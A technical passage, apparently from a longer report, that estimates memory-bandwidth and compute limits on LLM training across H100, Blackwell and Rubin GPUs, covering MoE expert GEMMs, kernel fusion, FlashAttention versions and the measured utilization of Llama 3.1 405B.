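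In the backward pass, the GEMM for the input gradient writes 8,192 BF16 values per token instead of 3,584, which cuts the margin on Rubin to 1.6. The GEMM for the weight gradient usually adds its result to a running total in 32-bit numbers, so it reads and writes 4 bytes for every weight. Its traffic comes to 289 MB, which takes 15.1 microseconds on Rubin, while the arithmetic takes 13.7. So one of the three large GEMMs for this weight matrix is slightly memory-bound on Rubin, even in a dense model with 8,192 tokens. On the H100 in BF16, the arithmetic for the same GEMM takes almost four times as long as its traffic.

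Measurements on Blackwell suggest that these margins are somewhat pessimistic. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a 2026 report from the Allen Institute for AI, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues timed a BF16 GEMM with 8,192 inputs and 81,920 outputs on NVIDIA's B300. With 128 tokens it ran at 854 TFLOP/s, about 85% of what the roofline allows at 8 TB/s. With 2,048 tokens it reached 1,422 TFLOP/s, 63% of the B300's peak of 2,250, and larger batches did not increase throughput further. The largest GEMMs ran at the chip's power limit. If Rubin also reached only 63% of its NVFP4 peak, its effective ridge point would be lower, the margin of 2.3 would rise to 3.7, and the weight-gradient GEMM would be compute-bound after all.

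### Expert GEMMs

DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, sends each token through 8 of its 256 routed experts and through one shared expert. The first GEMM in an expert has 7,168 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The table gives its intensity in the forward pass and the highest share of peak the roofline allows.

| Tokens per expert | H100 in FP8, FLOP per byte | Share of peak | Rubin in NVFP4, FLOP per byte | Share of peak |
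|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 451 | 76% | 765 | 42% |
| 1,024 | 1,334 | 100% | 2,071 | 100% |

With 1,024 tokens, the GEMM is barely compute-bound on Rubin, with an arithmetic intensity 1.14 times the ridge point. With 256 tokens, it is memory-bound on both Rubin and the H100. Rubin still runs it 9.7 times as fast as the H100, compared with 17.7 times for a compute-bound GEMM.

The weight-gradient GEMM moves much more data per FLOP, because the gradient's size does not depend on how many tokens the expert receives. With 1,024 tokens and the same 32-bit accumulation as before, the roofline limit is 41% of peak on the H100 and 14% on Rubin. An expert of this shape needs about 9,100 tokens before its weight-gradient GEMM becomes compute-bound on Rubin.

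The number of tokens each expert receives depends on how many GPUs pool their tokens. Under expert parallelism, each GPU holds some of the experts, and the other GPUs send it the tokens those experts need. Tao and colleagues calculate the average number of tokens per expert as the tokens per GPU, times the experts used per token, times the number of GPUs in the group, divided by the total number of experts. If each GPU processes 4,096 tokens at a time with DeepSeek-V3's routing, each expert receives 256 tokens in a group of 2 GPUs, 1,024 in a group of 8 and 8,192 in a group of 64. The typical training set-ups that Tao and colleagues list have about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per expert. Pretraining can therefore keep the forward expert GEMMs compute-bound on Rubin, but many weight-gradient GEMMs would remain memory-bound.

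Narrower experts lower the intensity however many tokens arrive. Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *SonicMoE*, derive the intensity of an expert's forward pass in BF16 as

3 ÷ (2/d + 2/n + 3/T),

where d is the model's width, n the expert's internal width and T the number of tokens it receives. For DeepSeek-V3, with d at 7,168 and n at 2,048, the intensity cannot exceed 2,389 FLOP per byte. If the experts were a quarter as wide and each token used four times as many, the FLOP would stay the same but the ceiling would fall to 717. Each token's vector would then pass in and out of four times as many experts for the same arithmetic.

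*Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) divided 65,536 tokens evenly among a growing number of experts and found that compute time rose sharply although the FLOP count stayed constant. Tao and colleagues split one projection into four or eight narrower experts, all of which still processed every token, and lost only 4% to 6% of throughput at 256 to 4,096 tokens, so the number of experts alone doesn't explain the slowdown. At 128 tokens or fewer, the split versions ran at about 60% of the speed of the single GEMM, although they read the same weights. Small expert GEMMs therefore lose time to kernel inefficiency as well as to HBM traffic. According to *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a model of MoE training costs, treating the experts as a single dense GEMM can overstate utilization by up to a factor of ten.

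### Element-wise operations and conversion

Normalization, residual additions, rotation and SwiGLU do little arithmetic per value and run on the GPU's general-purpose units. On the H100, these units do 256 FLOP per clock cycle in each multiprocessor, compared with 4,096 for the matrix units, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). Across the whole chip, the general-purpose units do about 62 TFLOP/s. At that rate, an operation needs only about 18 FLOP per byte to keep them busy. These operations do less, and they are memory-bound on both chips.

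How long these operations take depends on how many bytes they move. For each token, a normalization reads 8,192 BF16 values and writes as many, which comes to 33 KB. SwiGLU reads 57,344 values and writes 28,672, or 172 KB, and its backward pass moves 287 KB. Over both passes, the element-wise operations in the layer move about 0.9 MB per token.

Low-precision training adds format conversions. The software reads each matrix of activations or gradients in BF16 and typically writes two copies in the shorter format. It needs two because values that share a scale factor must lie along the dimension the GEMM sums over, and the weight-gradient GEMM sums over tokens while the other GEMM that uses the matrix sums over features. The conversions move 4 bytes per value in FP8 and 3.1 in NVFP4, or about 0.5 and 0.4 MB per token.

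The next table gives the shortest possible times for the layer's forward and backward passes on one GPU if GEMMs run at peak, every other operation is a separate kernel running at full HBM bandwidth, and nothing overlaps.

| Time in milliseconds | H100, BF16 | H100, FP8 | Rubin, BF16 | Rubin, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMMs | 42.5 | 21.3 | 10.5 | 1.20 |
| SwiGLU | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
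| Residual additions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Normalization | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Rotation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Conversion | – | 1.34 | – | 0.18 |
| Total | 44.7 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 1.77 |
| Share outside GEMMs | 5% | 14% | 4% | 32% |

In BF16, the memory-bound operations take a slightly smaller share of the layer's time on Rubin than on the H100. When each chip uses its fastest format, their share rises from 14% on the H100 to 32% on Rubin. The layer runs 14 times as fast on Rubin, while peak throughput is 17.7 times as high. If Rubin's GEMMs reached only 63% of peak, as the B300's did, the memory-bound share would be 23%.

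Splitting a layer across GPUs can raise the share. In the performance model of *RPEG* (2026), a reinforcement learning system, normalization and residual additions do not shrink in proportion when several GPUs divide the weight matrices, because each GPU may repeat them for every token. Software can avoid this repetition by splitting the tokens among the GPUs for these operations, as Korthikanti and colleagues did on the A100.

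MoE layers also route tokens. The software copies each token's vector once for each expert the token is routed to, sorts the copies by expert and later sums the experts' outputs. For DeepSeek-V3's eight routed experts, this moves about 0.5 MB per token in BF16 over the forward and backward passes, not counting the transfer between GPUs. That would add 13% to the time of the expert GEMMs on the H100 in FP8 and 40% on Rubin in NVFP4.

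Small routing kernels can take even longer than their byte counts imply. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) profiled inference on 512 tokens with the MoE model Mixtral 8x7B on an A100. Choosing the experts used 7.9 FLOP per byte, and recombining their results used 0.7. The kernel that sorted the tokens did almost no arithmetic and reached only 5% of the chip's HBM bandwidth.

### The optimizer update

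Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Tao and colleagues store these and a master copy of the weights as 32-bit numbers, which takes 12 bytes per parameter. An update reads all three values and a 32-bit gradient, then writes the three back along with a BF16 copy of the weight. This moves 30 bytes per parameter for only a handful of FLOP.

The update happens once per step, however many tokens the step contains. Training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so if all GPUs share the update evenly,

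optimizer time ÷ GEMM time = 5 × (total parameters ÷ active parameters) × ridge point ÷ tokens per step.

For a dense model with 16 million tokens per step, the ratio is 0.06% on Rubin in NVFP4. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total as active parameters, which raises the ratio to 1%. If DeepSeek-V3 used 1 million tokens per step, the ratio would be 16%. The optimizer therefore matters only when the batch is small, the model is very sparse, or each GPU updates a full copy of the weights instead of a share.

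### What software can do about memory traffic

With kernel fusion, one kernel can add the residual, normalize the sum and write it in low precision. Another can apply SwiGLU to a GEMM's results before they leave the chip. Together, all such fusions cut the example layer's traffic outside the GEMMs from about 1.3 MB to 0.5 MB per token, and that traffic's share of the time on Rubin from 32% to 15%. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes merging small memory-bound operations with neighbouring matrix multiplications in the same way, so that intermediate results stay in the cache.

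Guo and colleagues use fusion to speed up MoE layers. Their kernels fetch each expert's tokens while loading the GEMM's inputs, which saves a separate copying step, and apply SwiGLU as the results come out. They also keep the matrix units working on one tile while the chip writes out the previous one. On the H100, the forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter MoE model ran 43% faster than with a strong baseline built on DeepGEMM, a library of optimized GEMMs. The backward pass ran 83% faster than with the earlier ScatterMoE kernels. In full training runs, 64 H100s processed 213 billion tokens a day with the new kernels, while 96 H100s processed 225 billion with ScatterMoE, so throughput per GPU was 42% higher. On the B300, the forward pass was 25% faster than with the DeepGEMM baseline and the backward pass was 15% faster.

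In *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), fused FP8 kernels cut an expert module's forward and backward time from 29.8 to 7.2 milliseconds. Part of that gain came from launching fewer kernels, so it can't all be attributed to reduced HBM traffic.

Fusion cannot remove all the traffic. The backward pass needs values from the forward pass, so the chip must either write them out and read them back or recompute them. Normalization needs a token's whole row, while a GEMM tile holds only part of it. NVFP4's tensor-wide scale factor depends on the largest value in the tensor, which may be unavailable until the chip has computed every value. Hiding the remaining traffic behind arithmetic is also harder on Rubin, because the dense forward GEMM leaves HBM idle only 57% of the time in NVFP4, compared with 85% on the H100 in BF16.

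A larger micro-batch, the set of tokens a GPU processes in one forward and backward pass, spreads each read of the weights over more tokens. It doesn't help the element-wise operations, because their memory traffic grows in proportion to the number of tokens. It also needs more memory for activations. Tao and colleagues freed almost two thirds of that memory by recomputing every layer, but throughput fell by about a fifth.

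The standard remedy for experts is a grouped GEMM, a single kernel that processes all the experts on a GPU, however many tokens each has received. On a B300 with 16 experts, this became faster than padding every expert's batch to the same size at between 256 and 512 tokens per expert. Grouping avoids wasted arithmetic and extra kernel launches, but the chip must still read every expert's weights. Uneven routing also slows the grouped kernel. With the total number of tokens held constant, median throughput fell from 96% to 89% of the balanced rate as the tokens concentrated on fewer experts.

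Even grouped kernels round each expert's token count up to whole tiles. Pedersen and colleagues found that this adds an average of 2% to 3% to the FLOP of large, well-aligned GEMMs. The waste is greater in very sparse MoE models, where Guo and colleagues raised throughput by up to 16% by adjusting the routing so that each expert's tokens filled whole tiles.

Converting activations to a low-precision format takes time, which reduces the speedup from using it. Tao and colleagues compared BF16 with MXFP8, an 8-bit format with one scale factor for every 32 values, on the B300. With 32,768 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 expert matrix, the GEMM alone ran 1.84 times as fast in MXFP8, but only 1.43 times as fast with the conversion included. With a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the MXFP8 version took about three times as long as BF16. They kept the experts' weight-gradient GEMMs in BF16 because the MXFP8 versions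 they tried were slower. The same choice would slow the GEMMs considerably on Rubin, whose BF16 peak is less than an eighth of its NVFP4 peak. If a third of the GEMM work stayed in BF16, the GEMMs as a whole would take 3.6 times as long as they would entirely in NVFP4.

Storing Adam's two averages in 16 bits instead of 32 would cut the update's traffic from 30 to 22 bytes per parameter. With large batches, the time saved is negligible, and the main benefit is the 4 bytes of memory freed per parameter, which can hold activations that the GPU would otherwise recompute.

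### How the estimates compare with measured profiles

Published profiles show a larger share of time outside GEMMs than these byte counts predict. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model training in BF16 on eight AMD MI300X GPUs, without advanced kernel fusion. GEMMs took about 60% of the forward and backward time, and attention and element-wise operations took the rest. For this model at the MI300X's rated speeds, the byte count predicts that element-wise operations take only about 11% as long as the GEMMs. Attention accounts for part of the difference, and its backward kernel was inefficient at the smallest batch size. The optimizer's contribution was marginal, as the formula predicts. Reduced clock speeds, not memory, caused the largest loss in the run.

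NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that GEMMs take about 70% of execution time for the dense Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Routing and sorting tokens added about 9% to the time of an MoE layer even after optimization. Communication and kernel launches also contribute to the gap between the two models, so the gap does not measure HBM's effect.

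Tao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on number formats. They trained the same small MoE model on four B300s in BF16 and in MXFP8. In BF16, GEMMs and the transfer of tokens between experts took 65% of kernel time, and other kernels took the remaining 35%. Switching to MXFP8 cut total kernel time by about a quarter, even though format conversions added time equal to 10% of the BF16 total. If the other kernels took about as long as before, they and the conversions made up roughly 60% of kernel time in MXFP8. Training ran 21% faster, although MXFP8 has twice the peak throughput of BF16.

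The shift is in the direction the estimates predict for a shorter format, and it is larger than in the example layer. But the model had only 3.2 billion active parameters, and with small matrices, work outside the GEMMs takes a larger share of the time. The 35% also includes attention and other kernels that HBM bandwidth may not limit. For a large dense model on Rubin, 32% of the time outside the GEMMs is a reasonable estimate for unfused code. Real runs will also lose time to attention, communication and imperfect kernels.

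### Text generation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Training on finished answers resembles pretraining, because the GPU processes all their tokens at once. Generating the answers is far more memory-bound, because each new token depends on the one before. At every step, the GPU reads all the weights it needs to add one token to each answer. In *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026), weights account for most of the bytes a GEMM moves during generation. The GPU must also reread a cache of the keys and values of every earlier token. Attention stays memory-bound at any batch size because each answer has its own cache, according to Patel and Singh's *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*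 (2026). They put the cache at 1.3 GB for a 4,096-token text in Llama 3 70B. If one Rubin GPU extends 64 such answers, it reads 86 GB of cache and 39 GB of NVFP4 weights per step. The reading takes 6.5 milliseconds and the GEMM arithmetic takes 0.26, so the GPU runs at about 4% of its peak.

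## Attention kernels on Hopper and Blackwell

The estimates for the example layer left out attention. On recent chips, neither HBM bandwidth nor peak FLOP/s is the main limit on attention. In each of a layer's attention heads, every token has a query, a key and a value, typically vectors of 128 numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. Softmax takes the exponential of each of a token's scores and divides it by the sum of those exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. If Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, attention is two matrix multiplications, QKᵀ and PV, with softmax in between to turn the scores into the weights P.

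### Keeping the scores on the chip

A direct implementation of attention uses three kernels. The first writes the scores to HBM, the second reads them and writes the weights, and the third reads the weights and multiplies them by V. With 8,192 tokens in BF16, the queries, keys, values and outputs of one head take 2 MB each, but the scores and the weights take 134 MB each. The chip does 34 billion FLOP and moves 545 MB, or 63 FLOP per byte, so the computation is memory-bound even on an A100. Longer sequences don't help, because the FLOP and the traffic both grow with the square of the length.

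Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, combined the three kernels into one that never writes the scores or weights to HBM. In the loop order of later versions, it works as follows:

1. Load a tile of, say, 128 queries into a multiprocessor's working memory.
2. Load a tile of 128 keys and values, and compute the 128 × 128 scores on the chip.
3. For each query, find the largest score so far, m, and take the exponential of each score minus m, which prevents overflow.
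4. If this tile raised the maximum from m to m′, multiply the query's running sum and running output by e^(m−m′).
5. Add the new exponentials to the running sum, and add the values weighted by them to the running output.
6. After the last tile of keys, divide the output by the sum and write it to HBM.

The result is exact apart from rounding. Suppose a query has a score of 2 in one tile and 5 in the next. The running sum is 1 after the first tile. The second tile raises the maximum by 3, so the kernel multiplies the sum by e⁻³, which gives about 0.05, and adds 1. Computing both exponentials together gives the same total, about 1.05.

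If the chip reads each input from HBM once, traffic falls to 8.4 MB per head and arithmetic intensity rises to 4,096 FLOP per byte, or half the sequence length. Each tile of queries needs all of the head's keys and values, but these take only 4 MB, so the cache can supply them after the first read.

The backward pass recomputes the attention weights from Q and K because storing them would take 8.6 GB per layer for a model with 64 heads. For GPT-2 on an A100, Dao and Fu's kernel did 13% more floating-point operations than the standard version over both passes, but it cut HBM traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) profiled a backward kernel on a B200 with 8,192 tokens and found that HBM was active 3% of the time and the matrix units 75%.

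### Utilization on the A100, H100 and B200

The first FlashAttention reached 25% to 40% of the A100's peak. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better among the chip's threads and raised this to as much as 73% in the forward pass and 63% in the backward pass. On the H100, the same code reached at most 335 TFLOP/s, or 34% of peak. Memory bandwidth was probably not the main cause, even though the H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak and twice its ridge point, because *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) made the forward pass 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the same chip with the same memory.

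FlashAttention-2 used instructions designed for the A100 and made little use of the H100's ability to multiply matrices while its threads do other work. That overlap matters because the H100 can do 989 TFLOP/s of matrix multiplication but only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, on a separate unit. With a head dimension of 128, each attention score requires 512 FLOP of matrix multiplication and one exponential for the softmax, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. If the two run one after the other, the matrix units are idle a third of the time. FlashAttention-3 alternates two groups of threads, so that one computes softmax while the other's multiplications run. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 TFLOP/s to between 620 and 640.

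FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, because Blackwell does not support Hopper's matrix instructions. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) presents a new kernel whose forward pass was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as that of a kernel written in Triton, a general GPU programming language. The Triton kernel reached at most about a third of the B200's peak.

| Kernel | GPU | Format | Fastest speed, TFLOP/s | Share of dense peak |
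|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 16-bit | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 16-bit | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | FP16 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | FP8 | about 1,200 | 61% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | BF16 | 1,613 | 71% |

These are the best results over many settings, and typical speeds are lower.

### Cycles per tile

A B200 multiprocessor can do 8,192 BF16 FLOP per clock cycle, twice as many as a Hopper multiprocessor. Zadouri and colleagues point out that it still computes 16 exponentials per cycle and still reads 128 bytes per cycle from shared memory, its on-chip working memory.

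For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, the two matrix multiplications of the forward pass require 4 × 128³ FLOP, which takes 2,048 cycles on the H100 and 1,024 on the B200, whose matrix units are twice as fast per cycle. The 128² exponentials take 1,024 cycles on both chips. Reading the matrices from shared memory takes 768 cycles on the B200. If the multiplications and exponentials did not overlap, a tile would take 3,072 cycles on the H100 and 2,048 on the B200. Attention would then be only 1.5 times as fast per cycle on the B200, and the share of peak matrix throughput in use would fall from 67% to 50%, for reasons unrelated to HBM.

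The backward pass has five matrix multiplications and moves more intermediate results through shared memory than the forward pass does. The last column of the table is for a Blackwell feature that lets two multiprocessors share a matrix multiplication.

| Cycles per tile on the B200 | Forward | Backward | Backward, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Exponential unit | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
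| Shared memory | 768 | 3,328 | 2,688 |

Without pairing, the matrix units would be idle 23% of the time waiting for shared memory, even with perfect overlap. This is a bigger problem for training than the exponentials, because the backward pass does 2.5 times as many FLOP as the forward pass.

### How FlashAttention-4 raises utilization

Like FlashAttention-3, FlashAttention-4 works on two tiles of queries at once and computes softmax for one while the matrix units work on the other. Blackwell makes this easier because its matrix units write their results to a separate 256 KB memory in each multiprocessor instead of taking up the threads' registers.

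FlashAttention-4 also computes some exponentials in software. It converts each one to a power of two, 2ˣ, and splits x into a whole number and a fraction. The whole number goes into the exponent bits of the result, and a cubic polynomial on the general-purpose units approximates 2 to the power of the fraction. The polynomial's error is at most 0.009%, compared with up to 0.4% from rounding the result to BF16. The kernel does this for 10% to 25% of the scores. At 25%, the exponential unit's time per tile falls from 1,024 to 768 cycles. *Attn-QAT* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, reports that raising the share further is counterproductive because the threads run out of registers.

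Finally, FlashAttention-4 skips most of the rescaling in step 4. It keeps the old maximum until the new one would require rescaling by a factor of more than 256. The final division cancels the outdated maximum, so the output differs only by rounding. A separate group of threads does the remaining rescaling so that it doesn't delay softmax.

In the backward pass, paired multiprocessors each load only half of one input matrix, but shared-memory access still takes 5% longer than the multiplications. Stashuk and colleagues cut the access time to about 2,430 cycles, less than the matrix units need, by storing partial gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. With this and other changes, their backward pass was 10% faster than FlashAttention-4's and their forward pass 13% faster. In a profile of the forward kernel, the matrix units were active in about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, or 96%, but this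 equals 96% of peak throughput only if the chip holds its rated clock speed. For the causal attention used in language models, which ignores later tokens, the backward pass was only 8% faster and the forward pass was 1.5% slower.

### Faster exponentials in Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

NVIDIA has since sped up the exponential unit. Blackwell Ultra computes 32 exponentials per cycle in each multiprocessor, twice as many as Blackwell. In a test NVIDIA published in February 2026, the GB300 computed 10.0 trillion 32-bit exponentials per second and the GB200 4.9 trillion. Rubin keeps the doubled rate for 32-bit exponentials and doubles it again for 16-bit ones, according to NVIDIA's description of the architecture.

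The next table compares the matrix units and the exponential unit for the same forward tile. The Rubin figures assume that a multiprocessor does the same number of BF16 FLOP per cycle as on Blackwell and twice as many FP8 and NVFP4 FLOP. These rates match Rubin's rated peaks at a plausible clock speed of 2.2 to 2.4 GHz.

| Cycles per tile | Multiplications, BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
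| H100 | 2,048 | 1,024 | – | 1,024 |
| GB200 | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 1,024 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 512 | 171 | 512 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | 256 | 128 | 512 (32-bit) or 256 (16-bit) |

In BF16, exponentials are no longer a bottleneck on the GB300 or Rubin. In FP8, Rubin's exponentials take no longer than its multiplications only if the kernel can use 16-bit exponentials. In NVFP4, the exponentials take at least twice as long as the multiplications on every chip that supports the format.

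These are lower bounds on the time, and the measured gains are smaller than they allow. According to the table, FP8 attention could run twice as fast on the GB300 as on the GB200, and NVIDIA advertised a speed-up of up to 2 times. In its benchmark with DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA measured a speed-up of about 35% for the forward pass. The backward pass should gain less, since exponentials were not its main limit.

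Low-precision attention has also brought only modest gains in training. The 8-bit kernels in *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) ran the forward and backward passes 1.10 to 1.40 times as fast as the best alternative for each workload on the B200, and 1.06 to 1.42 times as fast on the B300, including the time to convert the inputs. A fully 4-bit version was slower than the 8-bit one because conversion took up the largest part of the backward pass, and the matrix units weren't the bottleneck there.

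If attention stays in BF16, it takes a much larger share of the layer's time on Rubin than on the H100. Suppose the 8,192 tokens of the example layer form one sequence with causal attention. Attention then adds 3.8 trillion FLOP over the forward and backward passes, or 9% of the GEMM total. At 70% of the BF16 peak, it takes 5.6 milliseconds on the H100, compared with 44.7 for the rest of the layer in BF16. On Rubin it takes 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for the rest of the layer in NVFP4. Attention's share of the time rises from 11% to 44%, which would lower MFU considerably even with enough HBM bandwidth.

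Running attention in FP8 would help, but shared-memory bandwidth could then become the limit. NVIDIA mentions no increase in this bandwidth in its description of Rubin. If the bandwidth is still 128 bytes per cycle, reading the FP8 inputs for a backward tile would take about 770 cycles, even with paired multiprocessors, while the multiplications would take 640.

Rubin can also drop two of every four attention scores before softmax. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA claims this makes softmax and the second matrix multiplication about twice as fast, but NVIDIA presents it as an inference feature.

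### The lag between chips and kernels

The FlashAttention-3 paper appeared in July 2024, about two years after the H100. NVIDIA described Blackwell's architecture in 2024. The FlashAttention-4 paper appeared in March 2026, although its developers wrote in a blog post that they had first released code eight months earlier. Stashuk and Velikonivtsev's teams were still finding gains of 10% or more on the B200 in the fall of 2026.

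The lag is shorter for users of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. In the forward pass, FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, which implies that cuDNN reached at least 55% of peak where FlashAttention-4 reached 71%. NVIDIA worked with FlashAttention-4's developers on cuDNN, and newer versions of the library are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

A new chip's utilization therefore starts low and rises as programmers rewrite its kernels. The effect on a whole training run depends on the sequence length. When Dao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, replacing FlashAttention with FlashAttention-2 raised throughput by 4% with sequences of 2,000 tokens and by 29% with sequences of 8,000. In the example layer on the H100, raising attention from 35% to 75% of peak would make the layer 12% faster.

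Comparing MFU on a new chip with MFU on an older one with mature software therefore exaggerates the loss caused by the hardware. This applies especially to Rubin, because programmers have had little time to tune attention kernels for it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* reports that deliveries were due to begin only in the fall of 2026.

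## Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 on Hopper chips

Before Hopper, well-tuned large runs reached an MFU of roughly 40% to 55%. PaLM reached 46% on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports running a 1-trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 52% of peak. That figure is an HFU, which includes full activation recomputation, so the MFU was about 39%.

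*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 55.2% utilization for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation. Megatron-LM, the NVIDIA software that MegaScale was built on, reached 41.2% with the same number of GPUs and batch size. Better software and some changes to the model therefore raised utilization by 14 points on identical chips.

In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, these improvements raised MFU from 47.7% to 65.3%. Overlapping communication with arithmetic contributed 6.2 points, changes to the model's layers 5.6, and a larger batch 3.0. Faster kernels, including fused ones that save HBM traffic, contributed only 1.7. About 0.5% of the machines were markedly slower than the rest, which slowed training because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one.

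### Llama 3.1 405B in three configurations

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 126 layers, in BF16 on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the MFU for three configurations, all with 16 million tokens per step.

| GPUs | Tokens per sequence | GPUs per group | Sequences per group | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 128 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
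| 16,384 | 8,192 | 128 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 2,048 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

A group is a set of GPUs that works on its own share of the batch. In the two configurations with short sequences, the eight GPUs in each server split every weight matrix (tensor parallelism), and 16 servers form a pipeline, each holding about eight layers.

Doubling the number of GPUs doubled the number of groups. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each group had half as many sequences to fill its pipeline. Relative to the time spent computing, a pipeline with P stages is idle for

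(P − 1) ÷ (V × M),

where M is the number of sequences and V is the number of pieces into which the schedule divides each GPU's layers. If each piece is a single layer, V is 8, and the idle time rises from 5.9% to 11.7% of the computing time. This alone would lower throughput from 430 to 407 TFLOP/s, close to the measured 400.

Transfers between pipeline stages probably account for some of the remaining difference. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) explains that arithmetic cannot hide these transfers when a group has only as many sequences as stages, and here it has 16 of each.

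A shorter pipeline would have wasted less time, but Chu and colleagues needed 16 stages to fit the model into the GPUs' memory. They also considered replacing the pipeline by spreading each layer's weights over many servers and fetching them just before use, but the network was too slow. With one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the forward pass does 8,192 FLOP for every byte of weights it fetches. An H100 can do 19,780 FLOP in the time its 50 GB/s network link delivers one byte, so the GPU would spend more time waiting than computing.

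Limited HBM capacity therefore lowered MFU by forcing Meta to use a long pipeline. It could also have forced activation recomputation. The first stage also handles the embedding table and the last also handles the output layer, so Meta removed one layer from each, leaving 126 layers instead of 128. In tests on a scaled-down model, this reduced peak memory by 5 GB per GPU. This let Meta turn off recomputation, and the scaled-down model trained 17.5% faster than with recomputation and unbalanced stages.

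The third configuration comes from a late stage of training, when Meta lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens, so each step contained only 128 sequences. With 128 groups, each pipeline would have had a single sequence and been idle for almost twice as long as it computed. Meta instead divided each sequence among 16 sets of GPUs (context parallelism), which gave every group 16 sequences again.

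With context parallelism, the GPUs sharing a sequence must exchange keys and values in every layer before attention can start, and they do no arithmetic during the exchange. This adds little overhead for very long sequences. In tests on two and four GPUs, attention kept more than 95% of its single-GPU efficiency once sequences exceeded 64,000 tokens. Efficiency was lower when the software prevented tokens from attending to other documents, as it did in the actual training run, because some GPUs then had more work than others.

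Longer sequences also raise attention's share of the arithmetic. Attention makes up 4% of the model FLOP with 8,192 tokens and 40% with 131,072, counting only attention to earlier tokens. FlashAttention-2 reached at most 34% of the H100's peak, so a run that relied on it would lose utilization as attention's share grew.

The average over the whole run was lower than all three figures. Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 30.84 million GPU-hours comes to 342 TFLOP/s per GPU, an MFU of 35%. The average is lower because the total follows the 6ND rule, which leaves out attention, and because interruptions took up to 10% of the elapsed time. Reducing 400 TFLOP/s by 4% for attention and then by 10% for interruptions gives 346, which is consistent with 342. During one 54-day period, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, 72 of them caused by faulty HBM.

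### How much HBM bandwidth contributed

Llama 3.1 405B reached 41% model FLOPs utilization on 16,384 H100s, 14 points below MegaScale's 55% on 12,288 Ampere GPUs. The H100's BF16 ridge point is nearly twice as high as the Ampere chip's, so HBM bandwidth could explain some of the gap.

Suppose that some of the work speeds up 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100, in line with peak FLOP/s, and the rest speeds up only 1.6-fold, in line with HBM bandwidth. For MFU to fall from 55% to 41%, the memory-bound work would have to take 37% of the time on the A100. The byte counts from the example layer suggest that it takes far less. For a layer of the 405B model, they imply that element-wise operations take 1.4% as long as the GEMMs on an A100 and 2.7% as long on an H100. Even if real kernels moved three times as much data, HBM bandwidth would explain only about one point of the 14-point drop.

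Comparing different models running different software can't settle the question. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) ran the same training workload on the A100 and the H100, using the best layout for each. MFU fell from 59.67% on the A100 to 40.77% on the H100, so the H100 was 2.2 times as fast, rather than the 3.2 times it would have been at equal MFU.

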